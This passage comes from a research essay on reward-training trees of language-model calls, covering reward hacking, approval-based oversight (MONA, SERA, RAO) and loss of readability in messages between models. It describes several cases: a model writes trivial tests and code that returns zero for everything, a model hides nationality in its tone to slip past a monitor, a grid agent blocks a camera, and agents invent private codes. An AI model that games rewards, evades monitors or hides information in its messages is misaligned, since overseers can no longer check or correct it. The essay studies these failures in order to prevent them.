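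The method helps when the computation budget is large. With 500,000 tokens per problem, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 48 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 44 per cent after standard reinforcement learning. With 5,000 tokens per problem, it solved 18 per cent, compared with 29 per cent after standard reinforcement learning.

During training, the splits came to contain fewer functions. Decugis and colleagues call this size collapse and regard it as a form of reward hacking, because a split with one function is the same as writing the whole program at once. An invented example shows why training can favour smaller splits. Suppose each version of a function works half the time, while an attempt at the whole program works 5 per cent of the time. A random combination of six functions works only 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent, of the time,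 so a reward for average success favours the single program. A reward for the best combination would favour six functions, because eight versions of each function include a complete working set 98 per cent of the time, whereas eight attempts at the whole program include a working one only 34 per cent of the time.

The researchers used an objective between the average and the best. Their paper is inconsistent about whether moving the objective towards the best slows the shrinkage or speeds it up. When they tried a simple bonus for larger splits, the model found ways to exploit the bonus too.

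Whether the smaller splits count as drift depends on what they are compared with. The researchers wanted many functions because recombination needs them. But only 65 per cent of the solutions supplied with their CodeContests training problems contain any functions, so a model that stops dividing easy problems may be moving towards ordinary programming practice. The larger splits are further from that practice, because programmers usually choose functions to make code readable or reusable, whereas this training favours boundaries that let separately written pieces fit together. People might well endorse the result, since each function needs a description complete enough for someone who can't see the rest.

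### What a reward for the result cannot distinguish

Similar failures turn up across the wider literature on teams of agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 papers, systems and benchmarks. (This is Chenchen Zhang, who wasn't among the authors of *Recursive Language Models*.) The survey lists five kinds of reward hacking:

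- The root starts children that do no useful work, to collect a bonus for parallelism.
- One agent contributes almost nothing but shares the credit for a success.
- Agents write longer messages because a judge scores each message.
- Agents call tools they don't need because successful calls earn a reward.
- A model and the related model that judges it drift together until the judge's scores mean little.

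A shared reward for the final result is enough to cause the second item, without any special bonus. The survey covers selected cases, so it can't show how common any of these failures are.

Zhang also explains why training has trouble identifying needless delegation. When a root starts a child and then succeeds, the run doesn't show whether the root would have succeeded without the child. Among eight runs at the same task, some roots may delegate while others don't, but those runs may also differ in other ways. A developer could better estimate whether the child helped by repeatedly replaying a run up to the call, blocking the call and letting the root continue. That multiplies the computation needed for training, and Zhang found no method in the survey's collection that estimates the value of not starting a child.

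### Why much of it still looks human

Some tasks leave little room for unusual ways of dividing the work, whether a human or a model divides it. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent a run as a graph that links each step to the steps it depends on. In their experiments, subagents tended to help when the graph had a few bridge edges, which are links whose removal would separate it into independent parts. A single agent often did better when the steps were tightly connected. Adding agents or levels of recursion didn't reliably help.

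In the log case, a child can find out what usually makes a database refuse connections without reading the log, and the root needs only its answer, so this question is a natural one to delegate. Working out when the disk began to fill and which program was filling it might require moving constantly between the two questions, so one reader should probably handle both. These dependencies are the same for a person and a model, so reward for success can push a model towards the divisions a careful person would make.

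Fresh contexts can also help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares models that see everything written so far with models that see only their own subproblem. If the answer to an earlier step happens to match the final answer in the training examples, a model that sees both can learn to copy it instead of working the answer out. This shortcut fails when the surrounding text changes. A child that can't see the surrounding text has to solve the problem it was given. These experiments used supervised training on worked examples, so they don't show that outcome reward leads to clear subtasks. A child could still learn a shortcut from the wording of its request, and messages between copies can become harder for people to read.

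The evidence so far suggests that learned delegation departs only moderately from human decomposition. When training included no bonus for delegating, the trees that researchers have described mostly divided tasks in recognisable ways. The clearest reward-serving behaviour appeared when developers rewarded delegation itself. But the tasks had obvious parts, the training runs were often short, and the instructions sometimes supplied the plan. Depth and concurrency are also crude measures, because a tree could have the shape a person would give it and still contain requests that no person would write.

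### Comparing trees with people

No published study seems to have compared how an outcome-trained recursive model and people split the same tasks. The nearest, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), compared 48 human work sessions with 64 agent runs on 16 tasks, such as analysing data or designing a logo. The researchers turned recorded actions and screenshots into sequences of steps with stated goals. A language model matched the human steps to the agents' steps, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand. They measured what share of the steps matched and how many of the matching steps came in the same order.

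Wang and colleagues compared the workflows of general-purpose agents from 2025 with those of people. The workflows partly matched, but the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, where people mostly worked by eye. The agents also sometimes made up data to deliver a plausible result. These agents were not trees trained to delegate, so the differences can't be attributed to outcome training. The human baseline also wasn't purely human, since about a quarter of the human activities involved AI tools.

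*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark closer in subject, measures how often an agent fails to delegate when it should and how often it delegates when it shouldn't. It also compares the helpers the agent uses with an annotated list of expected ones, and sorts both by function under 24 labels so that helpers with different names can still match. But the list reflects its annotators' view of good delegation, and people given the same task might divide it in several other ways.

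A direct test would combine these methods. Researchers would give people the root's question, its tools and copies of the model as helpers, and record every request the people wrote. They would run the model on the same questions before outcome training and at several points during it. They would need the earlier runs to tell what training had changed, and the intermediate runs because they could otherwise miss a phase like the printing on Oolong-Real. They would also give people some of the subtasks that the model writes for its children, since the lower nodes may drift even if the root doesn't.

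Each sense of drift needs its own measurement:

- For unusual splits, researchers would match subtasks by function and compare the model with people, then people with one another. If two engineers' subtasks match only 60 per cent of the time, a match of 55 per cent between engineer and model is weak evidence of drift.
- For unendorsed splits, a second group of people would judge human and model splits without knowing which were which. They would need enough time and explanation to understand an unfamiliar split, or they might reject it merely because it was new.
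- For reward-serving splits, researchers would block individual calls and rerun the rest of the tree many times. If blocking a call lowers the training reward but leaves real success unchanged, the call was there for the reward.

The last test needs a measure of success that training didn't use. In the log case, rerunning the night would provide one if training had rewarded the model only for naming the right line.

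## Whether rewarding each subtask amounts to approval

RAO scores every call in the tree, much as Hugh rates every step Arthur takes in Christiano's approval-directed design, but the two scores mostly measure different things. A subtask's score usually reflects whether a child call completed the task its parent assigned, while approval also concerns whether the parent should have assigned it. If the scores measured the same thing, a tree trained by reinforcement learning could keep a good part of the safety argument for amplification.

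### Four meanings of a node's score

Suppose the root has three children working on the payment log and names the right line in the end. A developer could give each child any of these scores:

- Inherited result: the child gets the root's score.
- Verified success: a program checks the child's answer against the task the child received.
- Judged success: another model reads the child's work and gives its opinion on whether the child succeeded.
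- Endorsement: an overseer rates a step, such as the root's request to the child, before anyone knows its results.

| What the child did | Inherited result | Verified success | Judged success | Endorsement of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the unusual events from midnight to 3 a.m. correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | High |
| Invented events for 3 to 6 a.m. | 1 | 0 | 0, or 1 if it fools the judge | High |
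| Correctly counted the lines that mention printers | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low |

The last row shows the difference. Counting printer lines does nothing to explain the failure, but only the endorsement marks it down.

Endorsement is also the only one of these scores that is approval in Christiano's sense. Hugh rates an action by where he expects it to lead, before seeing the outcome. He gives a low rating to a plan that works for reasons he can't see, even though it would get full marks if scored on its results.

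Rewarding each subtask according to a judge's verdict is close to approval, since in approval-based amplification Amp(M) also rates finished answers. But Amp(M) includes a human who decides independently what makes an answer good. A judge of subtasks compares the answer with a request that a model wrote, usually without questioning the request.

### How RAO scores its nodes

Gandhi and colleagues scored subtasks differently in different tests. In the crafting game TextCraft-Synth, a program checks whether the child made the right item, so the score measures verified success. No program can check the subtasks that the model invents in Oolong-Real and DeepDive, so GPT-5-mini judges them.

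The judge's instructions cover more than whether a subtask succeeded. In Oolong-Real, the judge has to fail a child that found its answer by searching for words or patterns, because the child should have read the text or had its own children read it. In DeepDive, it has to fail a node that keeps forwarding nearly its whole task to children, even if the final answer is correct. DeepDive's subtasks should also be concrete and not overlap. Lyu and colleagues write that RAO's scores don't measure the quality of a decomposition, which is true of the crafting game but not of DeepDive.

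People wrote these standards, which cover both how a node works and what it returns. The standards may partly explain why the trained trees divided text in ways a person would recognise.

The judge's verdict still differs from approval. GPT-5-mini's input includes the child's answer, so a good result can make a doubtful method look sensible. The model also returns a single true or false for the whole run, so a node that delegated badly gets the same 0 as one that answered wrongly.

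The judge's ability is also a problem. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scores 0.35 on Oolong-Real, only slightly higher than the 0.320 of the recursive agent it helped train. Checking an answer about one chunk is easier than answering a question about a whole transcript, so the judge may have been good enough here. But premise P2 requires an overseer who stays ahead of the model, which a fixed judge can't do for long.

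### Criteria written before the child starts

SERA, the method of Lyu and colleagues, leaves most of the judging to the model in training. When a parent delegates a subtask, it also writes a short list of success criteria, with weights that add up to 1. It can't change them once the child starts. After the child finishes, a separate call to the same model reads the child's work and scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The child's score is

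s = g × Σ wⱼcⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, cⱼ is the child's score on it, and g is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 if it didn't.

For the stretch from midnight to 3 a.m., the root might weight naming the earliest unusual event at 0.5, quoting its line at 0.3 and listing what followed at 0.2. A child that fully does the first two and half of the third scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9.

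A model without training in this writes criteria that don't reliably track success. To improve them, Lyu and colleagues copy the state of the environment at the moment of delegation and let the model attempt the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside judge then decides which attempts succeeded. For each pair of a success and a failure, the criteria incur a loss of

max(0, δ − s(success) + s(failure))

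where δ is the margin by which the success should come out ahead. Take δ = 0.2. If the criteria give the success 0.7 and the failure 0.6, the loss is 0.1. If they give the failure 0.9, perhaps because they favour long lists, the loss rises to 0.4. Criteria that give the success 0.9 and the failure 0.3 incur no loss. Training makes criteria with a low average loss more likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there are no pairs to compare and the group teaches nothing.

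Lyu and colleagues avoided training the criteria on the root's success because the same parameters write the criteria and do the work, so the model might have learned to give itself high marks without getting better. The outside verdicts train only the criteria, which then supply the children's rewards.

SERA also rewards delegation directly, in a way explained below. Of every 20 training updates, 16 improve the way the model carries out tasks, two improve its criteria and two its delegation. These are the results on TextWorld-Sync, the game about coordinating several agents:

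| Training method | Average success | Outside judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 51.93% | 147,800 |
| The model's own criteria, without training to write them | 51.10% | 0 |
| The same, with training to write them | 60.26% | 43,700 |
| Full SERA, with the reward for delegation | 65.07% | 35,800 |

The second row shows that self-written criteria achieve little until the model learns to write good ones. SERA's whole gain over RAO comes from the two harder levels of the game. On the hard level, success rose from about 20 per cent with RAO to 54 per cent with SERA, although SERA's three runs varied a good deal. On the hardest level, it rose from about 3 to 23 per cent. SERA needed a quarter as many judge calls as RAO, but its repeated attempts at subtasks nearly doubled the training time, from 13 hours to 24.

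On TextCraft-Synth the gain was smaller, from 68.93 to 74.31 per cent. Lyu and colleagues also had Kimi, a much larger model, write and apply the criteria there. This gave 73.10 per cent, compared with 74.84 per cent for the four-billion-parameter model with trained criteria and no reward for delegation. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so the small model can replace the large judge in this game, but there is little evidence that it judges better.

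### Success trains the overseer

In amplification, a human decides what a good answer is, and M learns from his decisions. SERA instead uses a check on results to determine which attempts were good, and the model learns to write criteria that agree with the check. The parent commits to its criteria before the child starts, which resembles Hugh's judgment in advance. But past outcomes have shaped those criteria, and the model applies them only after the child has finished.

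Suppose the engineer wants every child to report which lines it skipped. If children that report this succeed no more often than others, training does not teach the parent to ask for these reports. If children that reply in terse codes succeed more often, then although no engineer would have written a criterion that favours codes, such a criterion reduces the loss.

One experiment shows how much it matters that the criteria agree with outcomes. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for criteria that gave different attempts widely spread scores, regardless of which attempts had succeeded, average success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.84 to 65.77 per cent.

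This reversal is harmless in a crafting game, because the program can check whether the child has made the item, and an overseer who disagreed with it would be wrong. But Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for questions that no program can check. SERA works only if the final result can be checked, and Lyu and colleagues leave other tasks to future work.

Errors in the outside verdicts can carry over into the criteria. On TextWorld-Sync, no program can verify the subtasks, so a language model supplies the outside verdicts. If that judge accepted confident, invented answers, the parent would learn to write criteria that favour them. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could game its own evaluation, with scores that drift away from real success. They rely on the outside verdicts to prevent this but haven't tested how well the method works when verdicts are rarer or less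 accurate. They have also tried it with only one four-billion-parameter model on two synthetic benchmarks.

### Subtasks chosen to score well

A parent chooses its children's tasks, so it can choose tasks on which they will score well. The bonus that led RAO's agent to launch many children on needless work was an extreme case, but the problem also appears in RAO's objective without any bonus. With D again the greatest depth, the objective is

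J = (sum of the average rewards at depths 0 to D) / (D + 1)

Below the root, these averages cover tasks that the model sets itself. If roots succeed half the time and their children 60 per cent of the time, J is 0.55. If the roots switch to trivial requests that every child can fulfil, and still succeed half the time themselves, J rises to 0.75.

When λ, the weight of the bonus, is 0, a child's score affects only the probability of what the child wrote, so RAO's actual update doesn't push the model in this direction. But the update also gives no separate credit for a well-chosen request.

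SERA's reward for delegation is meant to fill this gap. When the root succeeds, each request gets a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves (nodes without children) in its subtree. When the root fails, every request gets 0. Suppose the root succeeds after its first child divides three hours of log among nine children and its second child works alone. The first request gets 0.9 and the second 0.1, even if the second child found the line from 01:12. Lyu and colleagues list the equal weight of all leaves as a limitation.

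The formula rewards a request according to the share of the tree's leaves that lie below it, which is a poor guide to whether the request was worth making. If the root hands its entire task to one child, that request earns the maximum of 1. If the root divides the task among three children that delegate nothing further, each request earns only a third. The reward is therefore highest for the kind of hand-off that RAO's judge in DeepDive has to penalise. It still helped on TextWorld-Sync, where many subtasks depend on each other, but on TextCraft-Synth the average was half a point lower with it.

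*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging the request itself. A child can pause and ask the root to change its task, tools or step limit. During training, the root's own model reviews each such message and judges whether the original assignment was at fault. It faults the root for assigning a vague task, but not when the user changes the requirements halfway through. When it finds a fault, it writes advice, and training moves the root towards the choices it would have made with that advice. The final result also still counts in training. On average, this raised the success of small orchestrators by 10 per cent relative to other training methods.

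This feedback concerns the root's decisions, but it is given in hindsight and only when a child runs into trouble. A child told to count printer lines runs into none, so it has nothing to report.

### From process supervision to MONA

In 2022, Ought argued for supervising a system's steps instead of its results. Uesato and colleagues that year, and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, studied feedback on the individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. Later researchers found ways to produce such feedback without people, for example by finishing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer was right. Scoring a step this way is still outcome supervision, because it measures the step by its results.

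MONA, the method that David Lindner described in the interview mentioned earlier, keeps results out of the judgment of steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the best action aᵢ in situation sᵢ maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected later rewards

Under MONA, it maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, which is often 0 until the last step. The approval rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. Later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps, but the model can still learn long plans if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the model takes it.

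MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by combining two or more steps that would not have been enough separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the rating it is about to receive.

### What the experiments found

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for whether they cover the problem. Lindner described a typical hack to Filan: the only test is that an empty list should give zero, and the code returns zero for everything. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved the higher reward, but MONA's code did better on separate, good-quality tests. The two methods used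 the same scores at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the tests.

Filan wondered why the model trained with MONA didn't write trivial tests anyway, since these are correct too. Lindner thought the scoring model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, though its instructions mentioned only correctness. His team hadn't tried scoring on correctness alone. So MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack, but the overseer still has to rate the better step somewhat higher.

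The second experiment looks more like a call tree. A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always determines the right decision, which agrees with the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid the applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised her low debt. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that she had very little money left over. The model made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA model did about as well as was possible without that information. When the researchers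 swapped nationalities in the applications, the MONA model's results barely changed, but the other model's fell sharply.

The monitor seems to have had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect Gemini avoided the subject before training.

The third experiment is a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated from the original team's released data that ordinary reinforcement learning led to this hack in 91.5 per cent of games and MONA in none. The MONA agent did what the designers wanted in 99.9 per cent of games.

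A further test on the loan task shows what counts as approval. It replaced the overseer's judgment of the rewritten text with the result of passing that text to a decision model with fixed parameters. Hidden signals of nationality returned, because the first model learned to write in a tone that swayed the decision model. PARL trains a root in much the same way, rewarding it for results it gets by writing to children with fixed parameters. Fixing the children prevents them from learning a code together with the root, but the root can still learn which wordings influence them.

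### The price of approval

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning because it doesn't optimise the total reward. This can be an improvement when the reward is flawed, as in these experiments, but when the reward is sound, the model misses good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled Go experts but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacks.

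Filan doubted that Move 37 was a good example, because the professionals took it seriously once they saw it, though none of them would have played it. He thought some later computer openings were better examples, because a player may have to look ten moves ahead to see why they work. Lindner is optimistic because people can recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. He can often tell that a student's research proposal is excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it, so he expects training on approval to take systems well beyond their overseers' own level.

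Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of overseers. At one end, the overseer approves only steps that would help him finish the task himself. At the other, he plays out the whole task and rewards the real result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They used an overseer in between, who predicts how useful a step will be if the model continues from there. In general, the more the rating depends on actual results, the better the model scores and the less safety the method offers.

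### Approval in a tree of calls

None of the methods for training trees discussed so far works like MONA, but RAO would need only a few changes to do so. It would drop the bonus for successful children. A node's final result would train only the step in which the node gives its answer, not the requests it made earlier. An overseer would rate each request before the child starts, with access to the parent's task and everything the parent has learned so far.

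Under the invented figures for the log, a root trained with MONA would use chunks, which the overseer prefers, and succeed in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent using the shorthand. That is a large loss if the shorthand is harmless. The root might recover some of it by explaining the codes before the overseer rates them. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they make it easier to persuade the overseer to approve a bad step.

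Under MONA, the root model would have more freedom than one trained to imitate people. It could learn to split a task with a program if the overseer understood why that made sense. MONA therefore allows the root to drift toward unusual splits, but discourages splits that the overseer doesn't endorse.

Each child has one request, so an automatic overseer could rate the requests with about as many calls as judging the children takes now, and the number of ratings isn't the main obstacle. But at one minute each, 147,800 requests would take a person about 2,460 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The overseer would therefore have to be a model that predicts what people would approve of. SERA's criteria are a poor substitute for such a model because they are learned from the outcomes that MONA is meant to exclude.

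Heath's main experiment tested such learned approval. He trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour in Camera Dropbox and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best version, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9 per cent of games. It mostly failed at everything, so it had little opportunity to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. The classifiers also had to learn from examples of hacking, whereas MONA should work even when nobody can recognise a hack. The result leaves open whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

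Delegation also raises a difficulty that Filan described in general terms. Suppose an AI sets up another system, such as a computer program or a company, to pursue some goal. An overseer can check that the goal is right and predict that the system will reach it, but cannot predict how. He then approves because he expects a good result, which indirectly reintroduces reward for results. Lindner agreed that this was the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said that he had no general answer.

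An overseer who reads only a parent's request to a child can't tell how the child will carry it out. "Find the earliest event that explains the failure" is an excellent request, but the child might examine the log or invent something plausible. Rating the child's steps in the same way would help, because the overseer could then approve the parent's request on the assumption that acceptable steps will follow. That assumption has to hold at every level of the tree, so the lowest calls need as much oversight as the root.

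## Whether the messages between calls stay readable

An overseer rates a root's request by what he thinks it means. If the root writes "find unusual events" and the child has learned in training to treat "unusual" as "earliest", the child will do a different task from the one he approved. A reply can mislead him in the same way. His approval is therefore useful only if the models use the words in each message as a person would.

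An overseer who reads a terse code at least knows that he doesn't understand it. He has no such warning when a familiar word has changed its meaning, or when a clear message also carries extra information, like the tone that revealed an applicant's nationality in the loan experiment.

### What passes between calls

In RAO, information can move between a parent and its children in five ways:

- The goal is the text in which the parent states the subtask.
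- The context is a separate string. In Oolong-Real, the instructions tell the parent to put the chunk of transcript there and keep it out of the goal.
- The returned object can be of any Python type, and the parent can specify the format it wants.
- Stored variables hold these objects. The parent's code can combine them and pass the result to another child, so some replies may never appear in the parent's own context.
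- In TextCraft-Synth, all the nodes share an inventory, so an item that a child crafts reaches the parent without any text.

The tests differ in how much room these channels leave for odd wording. A goal in TextCraft-Synth is a list of items and quantities with an optional note, whereas a goal in DeepDive is free text. Returned objects also range from a list of events with their times, which is easy to read, to forty unlabelled numbers that can't be interpreted without the code that uses them. Each node also writes a few sentences of reasoning before it acts, but these stay in its own context, so the parent doesn't see them.

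### Why outcome training might erode readable messages

Write π(m | q) for the probability that the root sends message m when working on question q, and c(m) for the probability that the child then does what the root needs. The success rate is

Σ π(m | q) c(m)

This sum does not depend on whether a person could read m. If the root and the child both swapped the words "disk" and "database" everywhere, the sum would stay the same, so plain English and this private code score equally under the objective.

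Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a related result about the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They study language drift, or movement away from how people use language, which is separate from drift in how a model splits tasks. They show that imitating a fixed body of text puts an upper limit on language drift, while rewarding correct answers doesn't. They add that the lack of a limit doesn't itself cause drift.

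In fact, reward makes some changes of meaning difficult. Suppose the root uses the swapped words in a share s of its messages and the child reads them as swapped in a share r. If they succeed only when they agree, their success rate is

sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)

With no swapping, the sender and receiver always succeed. If each swaps 10 per cent of the time, they succeed 82 per cent of the time. Even if they share parameters and always swap at the same rate, their success keeps falling until both swap half the time. Training therefore pushes them back towards English long before they could settle on the new code.

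Gradual shortening faces no such barrier. A root could go from "list the unusual events between midnight and 3 a.m." to "unusual events 00–03" and then to "unus 00–03", and the child might understand each version because it resembles the last. Because the root and child share parameters, training on short requests can teach the model both to write and to read them. After many such steps, a reader who hadn't seen the earlier versions might not recognise the request.

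*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that when a channel is limited or its use is penalised, or when training optimises it together with task performance, agents earn reward for sending only the distinctions their partners need. RAO limits each node's steps and context but doesn't penalise each word of a request, so it probably puts little pressure on nodes to shorten their messages.

### What keeps messages readable

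The model starts out writing ordinary language, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which RAO lacks, strengthens this tendency because it applies to the choice of words as well as plans. PARL's frozen children also help keep the messages readable, but only partly, because the root can still adapt its wording to them.

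Judges also discourage private codes. In Oolong-Real and DeepDive, GPT-5-mini can hardly judge a child's work if the request is unintelligible. In DeepDive it also checks delegated subtasks, which gives a node a direct incentive to write requests that the judge can follow. TextCraft-Synth has no judge to read the messages, but its goals leave little room for drift. RAO's tests are therefore fairly favourable to readable messages. Gandhi and colleagues don't report a measure of readability, so we don't know whether the messages changed during training.

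Few training methods assess messages individually. In Zhang's survey, two of the 84 entries give a training signal to individual messages, and only one of these estimates how the result would have differed if another message had been sent.

### Negotiating agents

The best-known early case of language drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI research group. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth to them. The researchers trained small neural networks to imitate these dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to make the networks better negotiators.

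When two agents practised against each other and both kept learning, their language diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one agent fixed as a copy of the model trained to imitate human dialogues. They also gave the learning agent one update on human dialogues after every four updates from reward.

These measures kept the agent fairly close to human language. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words people wrote, rose from 5.47 before reinforcement learning to 5.86 after. Lewis and colleagues point out that this increase might reflect a change in bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

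But the agent was much less successful with people. Against the imitating model, it averaged 7.1 points to its partner's 4.2, while against people it averaged 4.3 to their 5.0. It reached a deal with people in 67.3 per cent of negotiations, compared with 76.5 per cent for the imitating model. Harder bargaining could explain these results just as well as unclear language could, so the scores don't show how readable the agent was.

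Later work offers further remedies. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists freezing some of a model's layers, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalising divergence from the original model. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned a human-defined language while learning to hunt prey on a grid. When the researchers inserted messages such as "north", the agents mostly moved in the direction named. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to go that way. The results suggest that supervised language training can keep words tied to their human meanings, at least in a very small vocabulary.

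### Reasoning text under reward

Most of the recent evidence concerns the reasoning that a single model writes for itself. Sullivan and Koller report earlier findings that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. A penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller also cite Jose (2025), who found unintelligible passages in the reasoning of several leading models. Removing those passages made the models' answers considerably worse, which suggests that the models were using them.

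Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

where x is a prompt, P is the distribution of what people would write and π is the model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model gives lower probability to things people would write. They prove that any fixed limit on LD also limits the reward a model can earn. They take this as support for a concern that Baker and colleagues raised in 2025, that developers may have to give up some performance to keep reasoning easy to monitor.

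The theorem is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because LD covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.14 from the answers alone. If the model is wrong only once in a million, the divergence is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The model's sentences could remain plain English throughout. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if correct answers follow reasoning that would lead people to wrong ones, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. However, a model can also reach more correct answers by reasoning better in ordinary words.

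Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning on correct answers or by imitation of worked solutions, with five runs of each. To test readability, they cut the reasoning off at ten points and gave each truncated version, without the question, to three other models. These models had to guess the original model's answer, whether or not it was right.

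| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Readability, reinforcement learning minus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

A negative number in the last column means the readers found the reward-trained model's reasoning harder to follow. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was less readable after reinforcement learning than after imitation, while Qwen's showed almost no difference. The results changed little when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

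They explain Qwen's result by its starting ability. Before training, Qwen often solved the problem but then carried on writing new ones, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new ways of solving problems. This explanation is plausible, but three models and one set of problems aren't enough to separate the effect of a task's novelty from the effects of other differences between the models. All three models have at most 1.5 billion parameters. The imitating models also had an advantage in readability because they copied solutions written for people.

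A further test replaced the three readers with models from other runs of the same training. For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained models were worse at interpreting one another's output than imitating models were, even though the reward-trained models had started from the same parameters and trained on the same problems. If the same holds for messages in a call tree, a model from one training run may be a poor monitor for a tree from another.

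Large commercial models provide less direct evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Gizmodo, the model's safety documentation calls this decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI bases the finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. It saw no evidence of messages concealed in unrelated text and found Astra less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

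Monitorability also differs from readability. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to mention incriminating information, which it could omit while still writing clear English. Reward may not be the only cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model reuses the same layers repeatedly as it processes text. The safety experts Fortune describes worried mainly that other companies would take such designs further.

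### Messages between language-model agents

Experiments on the messages themselves give mixed results. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) replaces a medical emergency with a fictional one, so that the models can't rely on what they already know. One agent sees the symptoms of a sick alien and another knows the remedies. Every character they send uses up a second. Between rounds, some pairs can also discuss how to communicate, with no time penalty.

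The agents kept to English when they had a limit of 2,000 characters, but developed codes that people couldn't understand when they had only 150 characters and could hold discussions to agree on conventions. A small language model's perplexity on the coded messages averaged about 1,700, compared with 320 for pairs that had the larger limit and no discussions. Weaker models didn't invent such codes but could learn existing ones from examples of their use.

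The study didn't update the agents' parameters, so it shows what capable models can do under pressure but not what outcome training teaches them. A new child in a call tree has no access to earlier rounds, so any convention would have to reach it through the message or through training of the shared parameters.

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, also worked with untrained pairs. One model described a picture and another had to pick it out from ten. GPT-4o often invented a word when it was limited to one, but almost never when it could use two. When the researchers asked it for a concise language, its flag descriptions, about ten characters long, led to the right choice 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary language. A receiving model that hadn't been told about the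 new language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 lower on pictures of geometric shapes.

Training models to be brief doesn't have to produce new words. In examples from *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models trained to communicate efficiently shortened their messages considerably over six repetitions but rarely introduced new words for the same item.

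Developers can also choose to give up readable messages. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text, which cuts communication time by a factor of up to 24. An overseer of such a system has no messages to read, regardless of how the developers train the agents.

None of these experiments measures how readable the messages in a tree of language-model calls are before and after joint training on outcomes. The findings on reasoning text show that success alone doesn't guarantee readable language, but they don't establish whether messages between calls would change, or how fast. A model's private reasoning can rely on everything already in its context, whereas a child call starts with only what its parent sends, which favours explicit requests. But a parent can send a clear request without revealing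 its purpose.

### A substitution test

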